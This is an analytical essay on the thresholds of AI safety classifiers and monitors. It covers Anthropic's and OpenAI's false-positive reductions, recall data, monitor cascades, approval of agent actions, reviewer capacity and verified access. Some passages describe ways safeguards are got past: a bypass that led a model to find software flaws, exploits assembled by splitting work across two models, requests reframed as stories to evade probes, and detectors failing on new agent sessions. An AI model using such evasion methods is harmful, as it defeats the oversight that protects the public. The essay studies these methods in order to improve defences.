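In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, while still sending questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. By then that model was Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, so the remaining false positives were probably also less of a problem for users.

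The new rules probably account for much of the 85%, because at launch Anthropic had deliberately blocked ordinary biology. Anthropic also says the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from risky ones. The company checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether the updated classifier misses dangerous questions more often.

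Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let everyone use the model to find flaws in source code. Anthropic still blocked writing exploits and searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers often have to work from because they lack the source code.

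How much of the improvement came from the classifier depends on how many of the old blocks were for finding flaws in source code. If half of them were, the new definition would account for 50 of the 60 points, and the classifier would have needed to remove only a fifth of the other blocks. If a tenth of them were, it would have needed to remove more than half. Some of the improvement may also be a reversal of the increase in false positives from July.

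The new definition also affects how to judge the June suspension. The Amazon bypass had mostly led the model to identify software flaws, and by September any user could ask it to find flaws in source code without a bypass. Either the original block was stricter than necessary, or Anthropic had become more willing to accept the risk.

Its announcements also describe these reductions inconsistently. The August post applies the 85% to all biology fallbacks, but the September one applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The 60% appears once as a cut in false positives and once as a cut in all cybersecurity interventions, including correct ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported both figures with the September launch, but the biology figure referred to August's change, not a further cut.

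Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing, it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If nearly all blocks were in those two areas, cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. Together, the August and November cuts would leave biology fallbacks at about 9% of their launch level, although Anthropic may not have measured both cuts the same way.

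Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the classifier had become more accurate. The main blocked categories seem unchanged. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need these to apply for access to Mythos.

### What Anthropic published about misses

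The best evidence on misses comes from the September release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows the classifiers' recall on harmful cybersecurity requests and their block rates on defensive work. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, and its recall on the harmful set reached the top of the scale. This supports Anthropic's claim that it had not simply raised the threshold.

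However, a classifier can score perfectly on a test set and still miss a small share of harmful requests. The score also depends on the current definition of harm, so requests that Anthropic had decided to allow don't count as misses.

The tests on finding software flaws have a further weakness. Anthropic took the examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged and used a language model to label them. If the blocking classifiers miss the same requests as the probes, the test excludes the worst misses.

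Tests by outside attackers help fill this gap. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. The attacker succeeded on none of the harmful queries and 2 of the dual-use ones. Because the test included only 100 harmful queries, the true success rate on similar queries could still be as high as about 3%.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits. It never got one from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by combining Fable's answers with the work of a weaker model. Such misses are hard to detect because each request to Fable looked harmless by itself. In Anthropic's own automated attacks, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

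The same system card gives both kinds of error for the model's trained refusals, which Anthropic tested with the classifiers switched off. The table compares the plain model, which developers use, with the version on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds written safety instructions.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model: harmful requests it helped with | 3.06% | 5.33% |
| Plain model: harmless requests it refused | 0.01% | 0% |
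| Claude.ai: harmful requests it helped with | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude.ai: harmless requests it refused | 0.59% | 0.34% |

Results on Claude.ai improved, with needless refusals falling by about 40% and misses barely changing. The plain model got worse, because misses rose by almost three-quarters and there were hardly any needless refusals left to remove. Many of the new misses were probably mild. Most of the model's shortfall against other recent Claude models came from questions about illegal drugs, where it often refused the request but then gave practical details meant to reduce harm. Reporting needless refusals and misses together makes these trade-offs visible, and the 85% reduction in fallbacks would be much easier to judge if Anthropic had also reported the change in misses.

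### Complaints and replies

Security professionals were among the most frustrated users. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French news report, describes complaints that Fable 5 blocked harmless prompts and that simple code analysis kept setting off its filters. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

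Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards might block some harmless requests, and told Fortune (2026) that it had wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could. It told Axios in June that it was being more conservative at first and would improve the safeguards over time. With the later reductions, Anthropic largely kept that promise for everyday users. Professionals have had to wait for its verification programmes, because much of their work falls in categories that Fable still blocks on purpose. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* had predicted that Anthropic would reduce mistaken flags but keep its aggressive overall approach.

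Unlike Michigan's benefits agency, Anthropic can lose a customer when it blocks an honest programmer, so it has a financial reason to heed these complaints and reduce false positives. The June suspension also gave it a strong reason to avoid misses, or at least publicised ones.

People who test AI models objected for a different reason. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score measured without the classifiers describes a model the public can't use, while a score measured with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it said it had tested the model with its safeguards on. On one coding benchmark it also reported a score for Mythos 5.1, which got 60.9% to Fable's 55.8%. Since they are the same model, the gap of about 5 points is a rough estimate of how much the safeguards lower performance on hard programming tasks.

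## Refusals, second checks and monitors: what happens after a flag

When Anthropic sent flagged Fable 5 requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, each false positive did less harm, which justified a lower threshold. The same reasoning applies to a developer's other options after a flag, which include giving a partial answer, pausing the model while a second system checks, asking a person to read the conversation, and banning the account.

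### How the response changes the threshold

The table uses invented costs. It assumes that one miss does as much harm as wasting 10,000 minutes of people's time and that each response fully prevents the harm. The last column applies the cost rule.

| What the flag triggers | Cost if the case is harmless | Worth doing if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for an automatic second check | 1 second | 0.0002% |
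| Fallback to a weaker model | 1 minute | 0.01% |
| Partial answer | 3 minutes | 0.03% |
| Refusal | 10 minutes | 0.1% |
| Review by a person | 15 minutes of staff time | 0.15% |
| Account ban | 40 hours | 19% |

A developer who used the refusal threshold for everything would ban some accounts that were almost certainly honest.

The harm from a false positive can also vary between products. OpenAI monitors agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model for signs that they are doing something the user didn't ask for. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor can pause a conversation it flags as seriously risky. In some products the user then reads an explanation and decides whether to resume, so a false positive wastes a minute or two. But nobody can resume a conversation stopped on the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own software, so a false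 positive there could waste hours of work. That is a reason to set a higher threshold on the API, unless misses are also more harmful there because fewer people are watching the agent.

### Letting a second check decide

Anthropic's newest classifiers for weapons queries, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations during every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads both sides of the conversation. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) and refuses if the result is too high.

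Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system refused 0.05%. In the invented service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. The probe's many false alarms are acceptable because an honest user never notices an escalation that the second stage clears.

If $r_1$ and $f_1$ are the recall and false positive rate of the first check, and $r_2$ and $f_2$ are those of the second check on the cases it receives, the whole system has

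$$r = r_1 r_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

The second check can remove false positives but can't recover a harmful case that the first one let through, so the first threshold has to be low. In an earlier version of the system, the team set it low enough that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from the team's own tests.

Two stages also use much less compute than running the larger model on everything. In that earlier version, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages used about 0.43 (1/3 + 0.1) of the compute needed to run the larger model on everything. A probe adds almost no compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. With a probe as the first stage, the fraction falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier version's. Anthropic puts the total at roughly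 1% of the compute used to run the main model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with the 2025 system to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design, the drop is only about a third. The rest probably came from other changes, such as different training data or different traffic.

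OpenAI uses a similar design and adds a pause. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have classifiers that read the models' activations in some higher-risk uses. If the classifiers flag a likely harmful answer, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check reviews the content. It then blocks the answer or resumes sending it, so a false alarm causes only a short delay.

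A two-stage monitor also covers every GPT-5.6 conversation. The first stage only checks whether the topic is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so it presumably flags a lot of school homework. A second model then reasons about whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. Fable 5's classifiers also flagged nearly all biology at launch, but each flag switched the user to a weaker model.

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, so its recall on ordinary harmful requests may be higher.

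| Recall of the GPT-5.6 monitor | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| From the user's prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| From the model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure seems to count a case as caught if the monitor flagged either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks made independent mistakes, together they would catch about 95% of the cybersecurity cases. They caught 80.6%, barely more than the answer check alone, so they must miss mostly the same cases. Anthropic's two stages complement each other better. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

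OpenAI gave no false positive rate for the GPT-5.6 monitor, which makes its 94.8% recall hard to judge. OpenAI reported that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledged that this can inconvenience honest users, and it let them retry on a weaker model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the tenfold increase in blocked activity is honest work.

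A second stage can't help much if the first ranks cases badly. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the biotechnology company LatchBio tested six openly available safety classifiers on 33 disguised biological threats and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, flagging 76% of them, but it also flagged 55% of the legitimate research. As a first stage, it would send over half of the legitimate research to the second check and still let about a quarter of the threats through.

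Another classifier, Shieldstral, gave the average routine task a danger score 14 times that of the average threat. It mostly ranked routine tasks as more dangerous than threats, so no threshold could work well. The test was small and several of the classifiers were not built for biology, so it is weak evidence about large developers' private systems.

### Refusals and partial answers

A model's trained refusals come before any of these monitors. OpenAI reports how the model alone responds to biology prompts. Higher scores in the table are better.

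| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response to severe prompts | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Safe response to dual-use prompts | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| No needless refusal of benign prompts | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

If the scores are shares of prompts, needless refusals fell from 8.3% with GPT-5.5 to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while unsafe responses to severe prompts rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. If one biology prompt in 1,000 were severe, GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 4,800 fewer needless refusals for each extra unsafe response. Many people would accept that exchange for mild misuse but not for help with a biological weapon. It is easier to defend when the model has a good monitor, which can still block some of the unsafe responses.

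GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures. Its rate of needless refusals was 2.2%, double that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its rate of unsafe responses to severe prompts was lower, at 0.2%.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reported a similar change in an outside test of the models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. Recall therefore rose by 4.5 points for each extra point in the false positive rate. If one request in 1,000 deserved refusal, that would be a good trade as long as a miss was at least about 220 times as bad as a needless refusal.

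Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give "safe completions", the most helpful answers that stay within the safety rules, rather than simply answer or refuse. It argues that a yes-or-no refusal suits dual-use subjects badly because the same question can have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. A student who asks how a virus enters cells gets an explanation without laboratory steps that would help someone make the virus more dangerous. OpenAI found that GPT-5 was safer than an earlier model trained to refuse, especially on dual-use prompts, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe.

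The cost rule shows why a partial answer can be useful. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, so a model that can only answer or refuse should refuse when the probability of harm is above 1%. Now add a partial answer that prevents 90% of the harm and is 30% as bad for an honest user as a refusal. The best policy then has two thresholds, with full answers below about 0.3%, partial answers between 0.3% and 6.6%, and refusals above 6.6%. Requests between 0.3% and 1% now get a partial answer instead of a full one, and those between 1% and 6.6% get some help instead of a refusal.

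Partial answers are harder to count, though. SecureBio treated a reply as a refusal if it gave no substantive answer, and noted that the other replies varied in risk. A developer that reports only refusals and non-refusals can't show whether its partial answers leave out a large, dangerous part of the information or a small, harmless one.

### Monitors that approve an agent's actions

A coding agent can delete files, send data to other computers and change a company's systems. Users can approve each risky action themselves, but many stop reading the requests. Developers now offer classifiers that approve actions for users.

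Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code also has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. The second reasons through only the actions that the first flagged. Anthropic published the error rates for both stages.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
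| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms but also releases about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first had stopped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

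If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone would be better than using both only if a miss were at least about 780 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block usually does little harm, because Claude is given the reason and tries a safer approach. If each retry took 10 seconds, 780 of them would take about two hours, and deleting a customer database could easily do more harm than that delay. But needless blocks would also interrupt the user, because Claude Code stops and asks the user after 20 blocks in a session. With the first stage alone, that would happen after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with 5,000 with both stages. Auto mode would then lose much of its purpose, which is to let Claude work for hours without interruption.

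OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to a typical 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Without the reviewer, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

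Those 7 denials are about 1% of reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions. Neither figure is a false positive rate, since some of the denials were probably correct. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. To correct false alarms, OpenAI lets users approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse it.

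A third coding agent, Qwen Code, also uses a quick check followed by a slower one, as *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes.

A person could do the job of these reviewers, but may do it worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each did a coding task where the command in one approval request was secretly replaced with a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

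The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. Anthropic also gave no comparison of how often people and the classifier blocked safe commands in this study. But the gap is too large for those problems to explain easily. Dangerous commands are rare in real work too, and that rarity makes people more likely to miss them.

### How review capacity limits the threshold

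If a flag sends a case to a person, the number of people available limits how many cases the monitor can flag. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the basic condition. If $V$ cases need review, each takes $L$ hours and reviewers have $C$ hours, then proper review is possible only if $V \times L \le C$. When nearly all flags are false, $V$ is about the false positive rate $f$ times the number of cases $N$, so

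$$f \le \frac{C}{N L}$$

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents a week and that people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. If each review took 15 minutes and each reviewer spent 30 hours a week on them, reading every flagged transcript would take about 830 people. If the monitors were limited to 50 flags a week, the number people now review, their false positive rate could be at most one in a million, and they would probably miss many real problems.

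Companies therefore often have AI agents look at the flagged cases first. This adds a stage to the cascade, and errors at that stage matter a great deal. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 flagged transcripts contain a real problem. If people read a random 50 each week, they would find one real problem every two weeks on average. If an AI reviewer picked the 50 and half of them had real problems, people would find 25 a week. But they would not read any transcript the reviewer wrongly ranked low, however good the original monitor was.

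*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity, rather than a precision target, usually determines a monitor's false positive rate in practice. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, where staffing sets the cap on that rate. But some monitors can't meet the cap at any threshold. Suppose a monitor gives scores from 1 to 10, and 0.5% of harmless transcripts get a 10. Even if it flags only the 10s, its false positive rate is 0.5%. If reviewers can handle a rate of only 0.1%, the developer needs a monitor with finer scores or a second check to sort the 10s.

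The formula also treats reviewers as equally careful all day. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of cases and then gets steadily worse.

For example, suppose a reviewer spots 90% of the real problems among her alerts when she gets up to 50 a day, and that each additional alert lowers her detection rate for that day by 2 percentage points. With 50 alerts, 8 of them real, she finds about 7. If the developer lowers the threshold and sends her 80 alerts, 9 of them real, her detection rate falls to 30% and she finds about 3. The monitor's recall has risen, but the reviewer finds fewer than half as many problems. In this example, the developer should send her no more than 50 alerts a day, even if she has time to read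 80.

### Banning accounts

A ban harms an honest user more than any other response, so it needs much stronger evidence than a single flag usually provides. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. If those errors are random, an honest user who makes 1,000 requests has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. A developer that banned people after one flag would lose many of its best customers. Waiting for three flags would reduce this user's chance of being wrongly banned to 1.4%.

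But the errors aren't random. A virologist or security tester may trigger the classifier with 1% of her requests because of her job, and would then almost certainly reach three flags within 1,000 requests. Repeated flags are therefore good evidence that someone works in a sensitive field, but much weaker evidence of bad intentions.

For this reason, OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts a coarse tool. When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes manually. It can then apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for verified access, restrict some capabilities or, in the most worrying cases, suspend or ban the account. This range lets OpenAI set a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for a ban. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without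 cutting off everyone who uses the product.

### Different thresholds for verified users

Verified access applies the cost rule to groups with different base rates, as PreCheck does for air passengers. A request for a working exploit is more likely to be harmful coming from an unknown account than from a security company the developer has verified.

OpenAI has at least three levels of safeguards for Astra. Accounts it considers risky get stricter refusals, which rule out most dual-use cybersecurity help. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders can get a more permissive version called Daybreak Blue, which is still monitored. When asked to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But with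 Daybreak Blue it fully completed only 3.5% of tasks in a test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, many of them presumably outside the programme's purpose.

Verification can also reject honest applicants and approve criminals. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 10 of them criminals, and the check rejects 9 of the criminals and a tenth of the honest applicants. The share of criminals falls from 1% among applicants to about 0.1% among approved users, which could justify a much higher threshold for blocking approved users' requests. But the standard safeguards will keep blocking legitimate work by the 99 honest people who were rejected, and the one criminal who was approved can do more damage than before because the higher threshold blocks fewer requests.

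To guard against stolen accounts, OpenAI requires individuals to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and anyone who doesn't is limited to standard access. It is also restricting access in what it considers high-risk jurisdictions, where honest defenders may need the model as much as anyone. Its biology programme is for vetted organisations, so an independent researcher or a student without a participating institution can't use it. Access to Astra's defensive features is opening in phases, starting with a limited set of organisations. A defender still waiting for access may face the standard safeguards when she needs to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects her systems.

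In early 2026, OpenAI began sending suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity. But OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that verification might not suit everyone, and the company planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. A user flagged by mistake would then lose one answer instead of access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

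A developer can stay within a limit on its average false positive rate and still wrongly block a large share of requests from some people outside these programmes. If security professionals make 0.1% of all requests and a classifier wrongly blocks 30% of theirs, those blocks add only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two remedies: capping the rate in the worst-affected group, or giving each group its own limit. Both require enough harmless and harmful examples from every group to measure its error rates, and several of the study's task groups had too few.

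## The borrowed rules applied to one hypothetical classifier

If the invented AI service copied its error limit from another field, it could flag half a million exchanges a day or none, depending on the field. To compare the rules, suppose its classifier gives every exchange a score. Harmless exchanges score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The service still handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful.

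Let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A threshold of $t$ then gives a false positive rate $f$, a recall $r$ and an implied cost ratio of

$$f = \Phi(-t), \qquad r = \Phi(4-t), \qquad \frac{M}{F} \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \times e^{\,8-4t}$$

The cost ratio is the one at which $t$ would be the best threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Recall | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Implied cost ratio |
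|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: miss at most 5% | 2.36 | 95% | 93,000 | 240,000 |
| Mammography: flag at least 5% of all cases | 1.64 | 99% | 500,000 | 4.1 million |
| Cancer referral: flag above a 3% probability | 4.58 | 28% | 23 | 32 |
| Card fraud: let through at most 0.13% | no classifier needed | 0% | 0 | none |
| Airport screening: certified detection rate | secret | secret | unknown | unknown |
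| AI developer: flag 0.05% of harmless cases | 3.29 | 76% | 5,000 | 5,700 |

Of the four rules that produce a threshold, the referral rule does the least total damage if one miss is as bad as 8 to 1,000 false positives. The developer's cap does the least from 1,000 to about 46,000, the triage ceiling from about 46,000 to 1 million, and the mammography minimum above 1 million.

### How each rule produces its threshold

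On a bell curve, 5% of scores lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the triage ceiling puts the threshold at 4 − 1.645, or about 2.36. Only 0.93% of harmless exchanges score higher. If the surgeons' 35% limit is a false positive rate, 0.93% is far below it, and any threshold between 0.39 and 2.36 would satisfy both limits. At 0.39, the service would flag 3.5 million harmless exchanges a day.

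The results are very different with the surgeons' older denominators. If misses are a share of all unflagged cases, the service meets the 5% ceiling with no classifier, because 10 exchanges in 10 million is 0.0001%. If false alarms are a share of flagged cases, as Linder and colleagues count them, the 35% limit requires a precision of at least 65%, which puts the threshold at 5.33 and recall at 9%.

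Flagging 5% of traffic, the bottom of the American mammography band, catches 0.4 more harmful exchanges a day than the triage ceiling but adds about 407,000 false positives, or about a million for each extra catch. Flagging 12%, the top of the band, would mean 1.2 million flags a day. These rates are far too high for refusals but reasonable for a first check that only triggers further checks, just as a mammography recall only leads to more tests. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* escalated 5.5% of exchanges, which is within the band.

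For mammography, *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* also proposes a minimum of 2.4 cancers found per 1,000 examinations. The service could never meet this minimum, because it would have to find 24,000 harmful exchanges a day when there are only 10.

Under the 3% rule that NICE uses for cancer referrals, the service would flag an exchange only if its likelihood ratio were at least about 31,000, which corresponds to a score of 4.58. About 11% of the flags would be correct, because some harmful exchanges score well above the threshold. If 3% were instead the minimum precision across all flags, the threshold would fall to 4.19, recall would rise to 42%, and there would be about 137 false positives a day.

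A limit of 0.13% on harmful exchanges that get through would allow 13,000 a day. Even the European Commission's strictest limit for cards, 0.01%, would allow 1,000. But the EU regulation measures fraud by value, so to copy it the service would have to put a value on its exchanges. If each is worth 10 cents to the user, a day's traffic is worth $1 million and the 0.13% limit allows $1,300 of damage.

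| Damage from each harmful exchange | Recall needed | Harmless exchanges flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | none | 0 |
| $1,000 | 87% | 20,000 |
| $100,000 | 99.87% | 1.6 million |

The fraud rule can therefore be the most lenient in the comparison or one of the strictest, depending on how much damage a harmful answer does.

Airport screening's detection rate is secret, so there is no number to copy. If the classifier had to match a rate of 90%, it would flag about 33,000 harmless exchanges a day. At 99%, it would flag about 471,000.

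### Weights that Google DeepMind has published

An AI developer can also state how it weighs the two errors instead of setting a limit. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* when choosing the threshold for a probe that detects requests for help with hacking. They weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate.

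The weights apply to rates, so they don't imply that a single false positive is worse than a single miss. In the invented service, one percentage point of harmless traffic is 100,000 exchanges, while one point of harmful traffic is a tenth of an exchange. With these weights, one miss would therefore count as much as 100,000 false positives. The threshold would be 2.58, with a recall of 92% and 50,000 false positives a day, which is fairly close to the triage result.

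The team originally gave misses a fifth of that weight, but raised it because the earlier version seemed to produce extremely high miss rates. In the invented service, the original weights would imply a cost ratio of 20,000, with a recall of 85% and about 15,000 false positives. Adjusting weights after seeing the results is a reasonable way to find out what one is willing to accept, but it makes the final weights depend more on the classifier that happened to be available.

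These results also suggest the invented curve is plausible. With the final weights, one probe design flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 8.6% of short attack requests. With the original weights, it flagged 0.21% and missed 16.7%. If its scores followed bell curves, the averages for harmless and harmful prompts would be about 3.8 standard deviations apart in both cases.

### If harm is more or less common

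The next table keeps the classifier and changes only how many of the 10 million exchanges are harmful.

| Harmful exchanges per day | Cost ratio implied by the 5% ceiling on misses | Cost ratio implied by the 0.05% cap on false positives | Recall under the 3% rule | Recall needed to meet the 0.13% fraud limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240,000 | 5,700 | 28% | none |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 57 | 71% | none |
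| 100,000 | 24 | 0.6 | 96% | 87% |

The ceiling on misses and the cap on false positives keep the same threshold in every row, so how bad they imply a miss is, relative to a false positive, changes enormously from row to row. In the last row, the cap would make sense only if a false positive were worse than a miss, which hardly anyone would believe about a dangerous request. The 3% rule always treats a miss as about 32 times as bad as a false positive, so its threshold moves. It flags 23 harmless exchanges a day in the first row and about 112,000 in the last.

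Developers have only rough evidence about the true base rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an accidental source of data. For eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors. The company later had a Claude model screen all of these conversations, and it flagged 62 as high risk, excluding those from Anthropic's own teams and deliberate attack tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

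If the screening missed nothing, finding no cases in 133 million exchanges is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 44 million. At that rate, a 5% ceiling on misses would imply a cost ratio of about 11 million. But paid contractors aren't typical users, and other kinds of misuse are probably more common. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users made such requests in about a year. The base rate is therefore above zero, but it can't be calculated from the report, which doesn't give the total number of exchanges.

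*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates for this reason. With the 0.05% cap, the hypothetical classifier's precision is 0.15% if 10 exchanges a day are harmful and 13% if 1,000 are. The paper also suggests checking only high-stakes decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. OpenAI's topic filter for GPT-5.6 works on the same principle.

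### If attackers adapt

Now suppose attackers learn to disguise their requests, so that harmful exchanges score 2 on average instead of 4, and the service doesn't change its thresholds.

| Rule | Recall before | Recall after | Harmless exchanges flagged per day if the service restores its old recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage ceiling | 95% | 36% | 3.6 million |
| Mammography minimum | 99% | 64% | 6.4 million |
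| 3% probability | 28% | 0.5% | 49,000 |
| 0.05% cap | 76% | 10% | 980,000 |

The service could no longer meet both of the surgeons' limits. To miss only 5% of harmful exchanges, it would have to flag 36% of harmless ones, just over the 35% limit.

The 3% rule does worst. If the service recalculated the threshold for the disguised requests, the threshold would rise, because a given score would now be weaker evidence of harm. The service would then catch about one harmful exchange every 18 years. This is correct under the cost rule, because a classifier this weak is hardly worth using at a cost ratio of 32. Someone who finds that result unacceptable must think a miss is far worse than 32 false positives.

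A service with the 0.05% cap might not notice the attack, because its daily flags would fall from about 5,008 to 5,001, much less than they ordinarily vary from day to day. To detect the change, the service would need to test the classifier on new disguised requests.

Kramár and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem. They had a language model rewrite attack requests as parts of a story, and counted only rewrites that still got a harmful answer. The miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%, which is like lowering the average of the harmful bell curve from 3.8 to about 2.6. The probe missed only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, a lower rate than for undisguised requests, perhaps because the jailbreaks' odd wording made them easier to detect.

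A fall to 2 is therefore a harsher assumption than the story test supports, but a persistent attacker can try many disguises and keep the best, and automation makes this faster. Anthropic reports that its automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt against its biological weapons classifiers in every comparison, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. The company says it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

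Not all attackers will adapt. If half did, recall at the 0.05% cap would be about 43%, but those who adapted would get past the classifier more easily and would probably include the most capable.

Recall can also collapse without deliberate disguise. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on one collection of AI agent sessions and tested them on another. None ranked the new sessions better than chance, although one design was nearly perfect when trained on the second collection. For the invented service, a failure like that would put the harmful average at 0, so a classifier with false positives capped at 0.05% would catch only 0.05% of harmful exchanges.

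### Which results depend on the invented curve

The fraud result holds for any classifier, because 10 harmful exchanges in 10 million are already within the limit. The curve also doesn't affect the 500,000 flags under the mammography rule, the 5,000 false positives under the developer's cap or the cost ratio of 32 behind the 3% rule. It does affect all the recall figures for the last three rules, the triage rule's 93,000 false positives and the other implied cost ratios.

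They are very sensitive to how well the classifier separates the two groups.

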